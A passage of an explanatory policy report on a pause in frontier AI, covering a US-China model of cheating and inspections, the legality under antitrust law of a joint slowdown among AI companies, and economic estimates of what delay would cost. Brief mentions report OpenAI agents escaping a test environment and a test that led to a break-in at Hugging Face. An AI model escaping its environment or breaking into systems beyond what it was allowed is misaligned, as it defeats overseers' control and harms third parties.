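| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
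| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | It cannot start |

Matching safety research extends the pause because Gan assumes it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Pausing is then worth more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspections. Halving the cost of inspections lets them afford twice as many. The calculation stops at month 31.8 because Gan's pause is due to end at month 36, and a country that started cheating any later could not catch up before then.

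Gan finds that the date is especially sensitive to the cost of inspections and the growth of compute. Governments could influence both. For example, the draft treaty would let its council cap chip production, which would make the response window shrink more slowly. Better training methods discovered in secret would make it shrink faster.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to a country's survival and to strategic control, and the results change sharply with the level of risk. His main example assumes a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. When he uses the 80% that his model of AI development produces, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made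 a race more survivable, and the pause can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario with a 28% risk, the countries have less to gain from pausing, and the agreement lasts a few days.

Deterrence also offers weak protection here. A 32% chance of discovery may deter a rational government from cheating, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as many inspections at the start of the pause, which is roughly three and a half times the most that either country would pay for.

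Gan leaves out false alarms and the military secrets a country might reveal by letting inspectors in, which makes a pause look easier to keep. In another respect, the model may be too pessimistic. It counts the follower as having won once it passes the leader's frozen position, but in Gan's simulation a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the most advanced stage first. The follower's temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it while it lasted, for instance to break into the leader's computer systems.

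The dates are therefore little use as forecasts, but the window shrinks for a reason that doesn't depend on the payoffs. If compute keeps growing, a secret project that starts later will catch up faster, even if the visible gap between the countries stays the same. A ten-month deadline for inspectors to find violations would be short enough when the pause began but too long a year later. Negotiators could include a deadline that shortens over time, or agree on a shorter pause.

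### How far China trails

Gan's six-month lag is close to most recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). A US government testing centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the centre probably has a political agenda and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap.

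The newest estimates are from November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests the gap could grow to nine months because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies are getting better at preventing distillation (training one model on another's answers).

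Bloomberg Intelligence found a much smaller gap, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The best Chinese model scored 3% below the best American one on a set of tests called LiveBench, compared with 15% below earlier in the year. A difference in scores doesn't convert directly into months, though. The two models scored 81.1 and 83.4, and when both get most of the questions right, there is little room left to measure how much better one is.

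All these estimates compare released models, so they leave out both the stronger ones that American companies keep in-house and any secret Chinese project.

The time available to answer a violation also depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. In Gan's model, if the lag stays at six months but the follower gets 41% of its initial progress from copying instead of 81%, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6, and the pause can hold only until month 2.5. The follower catches up sooner because a country that relies more on its own research slows down less when there is less to copy.

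This complicates the American effort to widen the lead before slowing down. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies adds about three months to the catch-up time, provided the follower doesn't compensate by doing more of its own research. But Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and Bloomberg Intelligence attributes China's progress to growing domestic expertise. If American restrictions push Chinese companies to become self-reliant, the United States could have less time to respond to a later violation, even if its lead is bigger today.

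American officials may not agree on how big a lead over China is enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that the answer depends more on fear of China than on test results, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

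## Whether a joint slowdown would be an illegal cartel

AI companies that want to slow down together have a legal problem that better inspections wouldn't solve. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised each other to improve their models more slowly, they would be competitors agreeing to give customers less. They might have a good motive, but American courts have given that very little weight.

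Cartels face the same difficulty as the two firms in the earlier example, and they tend to collapse unless their members can check on one another. Antitrust law makes cartels harder to sustain, because courts won't enforce their contracts and are suspicious of rivals who exchange information that would reveal cheating. If a slowdown were illegal, the checks it depended on could be used as evidence against the companies.

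### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

Courts judge most agreements between companies under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They consider the companies' market share and whether a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. An agreement between two car makers to develop a battery together has a good chance of being upheld.

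Other agreements are automatically illegal, or illegal per se. Competitors may not fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or jointly cut output, unless the restriction is part of a genuine collaboration. The plaintiff only has to prove that the companies made the agreement. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges in such cases, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Under either approach, private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

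The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice between the two approaches would decide a case about pacing. A court could treat a slowdown as a cut in output, and the firm doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production. It thinks companies would face much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own development schedule.

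A joint slowdown doesn't clearly belong among the agreements that are automatically illegal. OpenAI could still sell as many subscriptions as it liked, and its customers would miss only future improvements. Judges also prefer to reserve automatic illegality for practices they know well, and no court has ruled on an agreement to delay more capable AI.

The car industry provides a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four biggest American car makers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing smog-control equipment. The companies settled that year, so no court decided whether the agreement was illegal, but the government clearly thought that an agreement to slow innovation could break the law. The precedent is only partial because the car makers had allegedly delayed a technology that protected bystanders, while the AI companies say the technology they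 want to delay endangers them.

### The engineers' safety defence

The Supreme Court considered a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, making buildings unsafe.

The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so judges could not ask whether competition was bad for the public. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. Without finding that cheap engineering was safe, it held that the argument was irrelevant even under the rule of reason, because courts applying that rule consider only how an agreement affects competition.

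Later cases took the same approach. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their pay. The lawyers said higher pay would mean better representation, but the Court held that their boycott was automatically illegal whatever its social value. In 2021 the Court cited the engineers' case and told the body that runs American college sports to take its request for special treatment to Congress.

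AI companies' best economic argument for slowing down is that frontier AI endangers people who aren't party to any sale. That argument is of little use in court, because the 1978 ruling stops judges from counting the protection of those people as a benefit. The companies would have to argue that slowing down improves competition. They might say that customers can't judge a model's safety for themselves, so a common standard would let them buy with more confidence. That could justify a shared test, but hardly a limit on how capable models may become.

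Some experts would not want regulators to weigh safety against competition even if the law allowed it. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects answers from antitrust specialists, one contributor argues that competition agencies lack the expertise and fears that other social goals would soon become excuses for suppressing competition.

### From incident reports to a speed limit

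The risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. The ratings below are rough because no court has ruled on any of these arrangements between AI companies.

| What the companies do | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone to slow down | Very low | Private assurances to rivals |
| They share reports of incidents and security flaws | Low | Including costs, customers or release dates |
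| They use the same safety tests | Low to moderate | Showing rivals how good an unreleased model is |
| They agree on conditions for releasing a model | Moderate to high | Conditions that only the leaders can meet |
| They limit capability, training or speed | High | Penalties for a company that goes faster |

Companies can share useful incident reports without revealing much about their business. OpenAI, for example, could tell its rivals how its agents got out of a test environment without saying what the model was for or when it would go on sale. An analysis on the legal website Mondaq compares such reports, along with warnings about misuse and model vulnerabilities, to the cybersecurity information that companies already share. Companies come closer to breaking antitrust law when they discuss capabilities, spending on training or release dates.

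Rivals already cooperate on some security problems. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) cited a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies copying their models. Omeed Assefi, who was then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, wouldn't discuss the arrangement but said his staff monitored collaboration on AI.

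Common tests are riskier because their results can reveal a company's plans. If Anthropic learned that OpenAI's next model was weak, it might feel less pressure to improve its own. An independent body could reduce this risk by running the tests and giving each company only its own results. Evaluators who work inside several companies could also carry plans from one to another, so each company would need a separate team. A company can admit evaluators without its rivals' agreement, so that part of Amodei's proposal is much safer legally than the joint limits.

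In Holland & Knight's example of a common release standard, a model that could exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer could continue developing it or release it. Many industries write safety standards, and courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. But companies can also use standards to shut out competitors. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. The company and its allies had packed a standards meeting with people who voted against plastic pipes, on the ground that these gave off toxic fumes in a fire.

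The riskiest agreements would limit progress directly. Amodei has suggested that companies might coordinate on how much compute they use in training, how they structure training runs and how far they let AI improve AI. Pachocki's common limit on perplexity would also be in this group if the companies agreed to it, because it would cap the quality of what they sell. So would one version of coordinated pausing, in which companies promise one another to stop when any of their models fails a test.

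### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei acknowledged the legal problem in his September essay. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. He responded on 15 September, three days after the essay appeared. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, meaning that established companies were trying to keep newcomers out. The Indian Express reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson was especially suspicious of companies asking for both at once. New rules might make it harder to enter the market,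 and an exemption might let existing companies compete less.

Two days later, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier company that had a concern. He said nobody had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. His department was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, a much bigger request than a narrow waiver for conversations.

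Officials from the Biden administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies could collaborate on safety and security because the antitrust laws "don't prohibit that kind of work". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

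OpenAI doesn't think it needs a waiver for its current work either. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow down.

Lehane and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Existing law allows much discussion of safety, but neither Lehane nor Kanter said that the companies could lawfully set a joint limit on the pace of development. Amodei's phrase "safety conversations" blurs the distinction between discussing safety and agreeing to such a limit. Companies can probably discuss incidents without a waiver, but if a conversation ended in an agreement to train smaller models, they would need permission for both the conversation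 and the agreement.

Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. At least one would consider an exemption, and thought that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that they did so largely on the day Amodei published his essay, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him. They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

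Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety. He objects to the companies being in charge of the slowdown. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't mind the companies asking the government for regulation. American law has protected joint lobbying since a Supreme Court ruling in 1961, even when the lobbyists want rules that would hurt their competitors. The four companies could therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, even though it would be legally risky for them to agree on a limit among themselves.

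The plaintiffs have to show an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than similar behavior by competitors, since each may have made the same decision independently. Four executives who say in public that AI should slow down may just be expressing an opinion.

An older case helps the subscribers more. A Texas cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named them all and demanded restrictions on how cheaper cinemas showed their films. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred an agreement from how the distributors went along with the plan, without direct evidence that they had discussed it. Amodei also proposed a plan to his rivals where all of them could see it. But the distributors changed how they did business, and the subscribers would have to show that the AI companies did too.

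Proving that the companies agreed to slow down may be difficult. OpenAI had already paused some training before Amodei's essay, and Anthropic has told investors that the call for pacing doesn't describe its own schedule. Anthropic's statement may discourage people who want a slowdown, but it could help the company in court.

The damages could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slowdown caused 50 million subscribers to lose $1 each a month for a year. Their losses would total $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. The subscribers would have to estimate how much better the models would have been without an agreement. METR's figures for Anthropic's pace are only rough, which suggests that this would be hard.

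The case has so far produced a procedural ruling, which gives no indication of whether the companies broke the law. SpaceXAI asked the judge to separate it from the other companies and tried to invoke arbitration, a private process outside the courts. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the subscribers opposed this in October. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate the company from the case.

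The four companies also face a lawsuit with the opposite aim. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California state court to stop these companies and Meta from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. The nonprofits say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including their computers. If the nonprofits won, the companies would have to stop under a court order and would not need an agreement with one another.

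### What each legal route leaves uncovered

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. This is probably true of information sharing and joint research, but none of the existing routes offers much protection for a joint limit on progress.

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would greatly reduce the risk of a federal case, but the department can change its mind, and private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue. The subscribers could have brought their case even if the department had approved the companies'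 plan, although Mondaq notes that a court might find an agency's view persuasive.

The Justice Department and the FTC could also publish general guidance. In 2014 they said that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures that identify a malicious program. They distinguished this from information about prices, output, costs or business plans. Similar guidance for AI could cover incident reports and ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would not settle whether companies may agree on capabilities or release dates, or bind private plaintiffs.

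The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. A court must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time can be made to pay only the plaintiffs' actual losses, rather than triple that amount. AI companies might use the Act to set up a shared alignment laboratory. But the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, unless the restriction protects the venture's confidential information. The companies could therefore research AI control together, but the Act wouldn't protect a promise to stop making AI more capable.

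Only Congress can create a new exemption. Agencies can decline to sue, but they can't stop others who are entitled to sue under the Sherman Act. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed letting AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. Gold (2026) reported the effort in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, wrote that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not passed by early December.

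Even if the proposal became law, it would cover information, not a joint slowdown. Congress could pass a broader exemption, but if it was willing to let companies agree to slow down, it could also require them to. A legal limit would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and no company would have to negotiate with its rivals. However, Trump, who has rejected calls to slow AI down, could veto such a law.

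### European law

An American exemption wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. It can apply to foreign companies whose agreement affects the EU market, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide sales.

The European Commission has punished companies for jointly holding back a technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission said this was the first time it had found that collusion on technical development amounted to a cartel.

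Article 101 is more flexible than American law in that it permits an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

Washing-machine makers once met these conditions with an agreement to stop making and importing their least efficient machines. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission estimated that the benefits to society, mainly from less pollution, were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. An American court that followed the engineers' case could not have counted the reduced pollution in the agreement's favor.

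AI companies would still find the conditions hard to meet. The washing-machine makers could estimate the electricity savings, but experts disagree widely about how much a slowdown would reduce risk. The companies would also have to show that a milder measure, such as common tests, would not be enough. If every leading developer joined, they would also have to show that enough competition remained between them.

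The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts thinks carefully organised talks on common safety standards may be lawful in the EU, as long as they don't stop other companies from entering the market or growing. He distinguishes such talks from coordination that limits output or protects incumbents. He also points out that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover models that companies use only for internal research. Companies would therefore struggle to defend a joint limit on that research by saying the Act requires it.

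### Whether a freeze would protect the leaders

Smaller developers say a slowdown would do what Huijts warns against. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open models with support from the United Arab Emirates. He told NPR that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins will dominate the market.

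Nick Frosst of the Canadian AI company Cohere expects a private slowdown to favour the few companies with the most computing power, money and access to customers. His co-founder, Aidan Gomez, objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write the rules. Both compete with the companies they criticise. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, makes a similar argument from outside the industry. He fears that smaller companies that can no longer compete on quality will have to sell to a leading one or close.

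These warnings are convincing if every company has to stop where it is. But followers may catch up if only the leaders have to stop or slow down. Suppose that the leader's model scores 100 on some scale, the follower's scores 94, and each normally gains one point a month. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the rule:

| Rule | Leader's score after a year | Follower's score after a year |
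|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 112 | 106 |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 94 |
| Everyone goes at half speed | 106 | 100 |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the leader goes at half speed | 106 | 106 |

If everyone goes at half speed, the follower stays six points behind and needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current level. Under a ceiling of 100, the follower catches up after six months. This would probably take longer in practice because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer, as in Gan's model of the United States and China.

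A ceiling could benefit customers who want cheaper AI. Once several companies sold models of similar quality, they would have to compete on price and service, and people could download an open model almost as good as the paid ones. The leading companies would lose much of the advantage that lets them charge more. If they mainly want to protect their profits, they should prefer a rule that slows everyone equally to a ceiling.

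The leading companies would still have advantages even if everyone's models were equally capable. Google could still put its model in front of everyone who uses its search engine. The leaders would also keep their chips, which they could use to serve customers more cheaply. Some investors fund smaller developers hoping one will overtake the leaders, and they might lose interest if the law forbade that.

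A ceiling would let companies that are behind catch up only if it were at least as high as the level of the best model already in use. The low training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop them from catching up, just as it would stop countries that are behind.

A slowdown would also have to cover the models companies build for internal use. If a rule only delayed releases, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep improving their internal models while smaller companies caught up with the public ones. When the delay ended, the leaders could release the better models and restore their lead.

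Safety requirements can protect incumbents even if they don't limit capability. If audits and evaluators cost every company $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. Amodei's legislative principles avoid part of this problem by applying only to frontier companies, but a smaller company would face the full cost just as it caught up. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would make the cost easier for smaller companies to bear.

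Open models are a harder case because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A release standard might require companies to be able to switch off a model that turned out to be dangerous. That rule has a real safety purpose, but it would exclude every downloadable model, however well it did in tests, and remove some of the leading companies' cheapest competition. The standard could instead require open models to pass stricter tests before release. If the leading companies insisted on the switch-off rule, a court would want to know why stricter tests weren't enough.

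## Whether competition sets the right pace, and what delay would cost

Antitrust law assumes that customers gain when companies compete to improve their products. Economists mostly agree, and those who study innovation usually worry that companies innovate too little. But competition can also push companies to move too fast. This could happen in frontier AI, because outsiders bear part of the risk and the first company to succeed may take most of the profit.

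### Too fast or too slow

Suppose, with invented numbers, that company A has built a model worth $10 billion a month to customers but needs a month to test it. Company B will release a safe model of the same quality before the month ends. Whichever company releases first will win the market and earn $60 billion.

If A skips the tests, customers get a better model at most a month sooner, which is worth at most $10 billion to them. A gains $60 billion, mostly at B's expense. A will therefore skip the tests unless it expects them to save it more than $60 billion, although society would benefit from them if they prevented more than $10 billion of damage. A would make the same choice even if it had to pay for all the damage, so liability alone would not stop companies from racing too fast.

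The opposite argument is that inventors keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products. A company that expects to keep so little may turn down research that would be worth far more to the public than it costs.

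Whether a company launches too early or too late depends on how much of the benefit it keeps and how much of the harm it bears. Suppose an early launch would bring the public $100 billion in benefits and $150 billion in expected harm. A company that keeps 2% of the benefits and bears 1% of the harm would gain $2 billion and lose $1.5 billion, so it would launch. If the expected harm were only $50 billion but the company bore 10% of it, the company would gain $2 billion and lose $5 billion, so it would hold back even though the launch would benefit the public.

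Companies bear much of the harm from ordinary faults but would bear very little of the harm from a global catastrophe. Competition could therefore bring AI into hospitals too slowly while pushing frontier research too fast, which is an argument for letting existing models spread during a pause.

The 2023 open letter also asked whether people should automate all jobs. In *Pause artificial intelligence research?* (2024), the economist Avi Goldfarb concludes that jobs will remain and that long-run productivity will very probably grow if AI spreads widely. He finds the effect on inequality much harder to predict. If he is right, the economic case for a pause depends more on the danger of catastrophe than on the fear that jobs will disappear.

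Many economists who worry about AI have not asked for a pause. CTech's *The more useful the technology, the less incentive there is to stop* describes an 88-word call to action that does not propose one. More than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed it, including 16 winners of the Nobel prize in economics.

### Adopting a risky technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might be disastrous. In their mathematical model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. They assume a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. It then does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch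 back.

Waiting helps because the chance that a disaster is still to come falls with each year that passes without one. On these assumptions, it falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 such years, and to about 3% after 40. Each sector should switch once the expected gain outweighs the remaining risk, and the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first.

Companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the main example, a company whose sector would suffer damage worth four times its output bears half of that. Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives roughly these dates:

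| Yearly improvement in the new technology | First sector should switch | Last sector should switch | Last sector does switch if companies decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 43 | Year 30 |
| 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 59 | Year 40 |

If the technology improves faster, the first sectors should switch to it sooner, but the last should switch later. The last should wait longer partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when the distant future is expected to be very rich, a few years' delay loses little by comparison, while a disaster could spoil much more.

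The long waits depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which improves by 2% a year, so at first a company gains nothing by switching. That seems too cautious for AI, which many companies already find useful. Acemoglu and Lensman also study the use of a technology rather than research on it, so their results support a gradual rollout more directly than a halt to training. Their point about companies is more general, because it holds whenever a company bears less of the damage than society does.

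### Growth against extinction

A sector can recover from some disasters, but not from human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, a risk figure he says he made up.

People should keep using AI until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk to their lives. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an average American, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. As people get richer, this multiple rises, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. They should stop when:

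Value of a year of life, in years of consumption = yearly growth / yearly risk

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, they should stop when the multiple reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them:

| How quickly extra consumption loses its value | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
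| Faster | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| Faster still | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop once the multiple reaches 5. It is already 6, so they should not use AI at all, whichever row of the table describes them. Experts disagree about the risk by much more than a factor of two, so the model can't determine whether people should stop.

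The first row also implies that people should accept almost any risk for unlimited wealth, which Jones finds unappealing. He doesn't think the second and third rows have this problem, because in those rows there is a limit to how much money can improve a person's life.

In a second version of the model, people decide once whether to use AI, and any extinction happens immediately. Under the assumptions in the table's second row, they should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%.

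Longer lives make a much bigger difference. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, people should accept a 29% risk of extinction. Extra money matters less the more people have, but Jones weighs extra years of life directly against the years that extinction would take away. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk.

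Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, which is the main reason for a pause. A follow-up post, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds a choice of how long to pause. Its calculations, corrected in August 2025, show that some pause is best under certain assumptions. So a model of this kind can support a pause, but the result depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI.

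### When using AI reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers what happens if people have to use AI to find out. Delay then prevents them from learning about the danger, so faster adoption can be the more careful choice.

A small example based on his model shows why. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 35% chance of also doing harm of 4 in each. If nobody can learn anything, the expected result per period is 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4, so people should not use it.

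Now suppose that using AI everywhere in the first period reveals for certain whether it is harmful, and that people can withdraw it. They still expect to lose 0.4 in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that AI proves safe and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, and if it proves harmful they stop using it. The expected total is −0.4 + 0.65 = 0.25, so they should try it.

If people can't withdraw AI, trying it is a bad bet at this level of risk. At a 26% chance of harm, they should use it in just under half of the possible places, which gives them some chance of discovering harm before it is everywhere. Gans summarises the general pattern by comparing each case with one where people cannot learn at all:

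| How people learn | If they can withdraw AI | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists should adopt more slowly, and some pessimists faster |
| By testing or waiting | No change | Optimists should adopt more slowly, and pessimists should not change |

The argument for faster use is strongest for harms that depend on how people behave. Laboratory tests can't show how a chatbot will affect schoolwork over several years. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, gives the replacement of workers as another example and says that slowing down doesn't make sense for such harms.

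The argument is weaker for the dangers that most worry supporters of a pause, because a company can withdraw a chatbot but can't recall a downloaded model or reverse a catastrophe. Developers can also discover some dangers without customers, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

During a pause on stronger models, people could keep learning from the ones they already use. The pause would delay learning about abilities that only stronger models have, though a laboratory could look for some of these abilities in stages. Gans adds that developers may become so committed to one kind of AI that they have no safer design to turn to when harm appears. He suggests funding research on other designs, and a pause might give that research time to catch up.

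### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Delay is worthwhile if it reduces the expected damage from a catastrophe by more than it costs. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose that a year's delay forgoes 5% of one year's world output, and that a catastrophe would cost 50 years of output. Then:

Reduction in risk needed to break even = 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage point

This requirement looks easy to meet to anyone who thinks the danger is large. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The delay would have to remove only a fiftieth of a 5% risk, but all of a 0.1% risk.

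The cost of delay is just as uncertain. Suppose that better models would raise output by 20% over 20 years, a percentage point at a time. Starting a year late would leave output about one point lower in each of those years, which adds up to about 20% of one year's output. So the 5% in the first sum suits a technology that would eventually raise output by only 5%. The table shows the reduction in risk, in percentage points, that would justify a year's delay:

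| Eventual gain in output from better models | Catastrophe costs 10 years of output | 50 years | 120 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |

The last column is a rough monetary value for the lives of everyone now alive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values an average American life at $10 million, as US government agencies do, which is nearly 120 times American output per person. The estimate leaves out future generations, and counting them would make the loss from extinction far larger.

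The eventual gain should include only what people would lose by waiting for better models, since existing ones would stay in use. It might also be smaller than the models' abilities suggest. In slides on the 2023 letter, Goldfarb cites the economist William Baumol's theory that as some industries become more productive, growth comes to depend on essential work that is hard to improve. For example, if AI made legal research almost free, a court case would still take as long as its hearings.

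Counting the lives that faster progress would save could change the answer more than counting output does. Suppose, as in Jones's example, that better models would halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that a year's delay puts this off by a year. Then 0.5% of people would die who would otherwise have survived that year. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.5 percentage points, more than ten times the 0.04 in the table's top right corner. This probably overstates the loss from delay, since many of those people would be old and new treatments need years of trials. It also assumes a medical breakthrough that may not happen.

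Discounting, the practice of giving later costs and benefits less weight, also raises the break-even figure, because the delay costs money now while much of the damage from a catastrophe would come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 50 years of steady output is worth about as much as 26 years of undiscounted output, so the figure rises from 0.1 to 0.19 percentage points.

A rush at the end of the pause could cancel the benefit. If chip production continued and compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have four times as much compute after a year. They might then jump to much more powerful models, with less time to study the steps in between. If a year of safety research cut the risk by 0.3 points and the rush added 0.25 points, the net gain of 0.05 points would be below the break-even figure. A cap on new chips or a gradual restart would make such a rush less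 likely.

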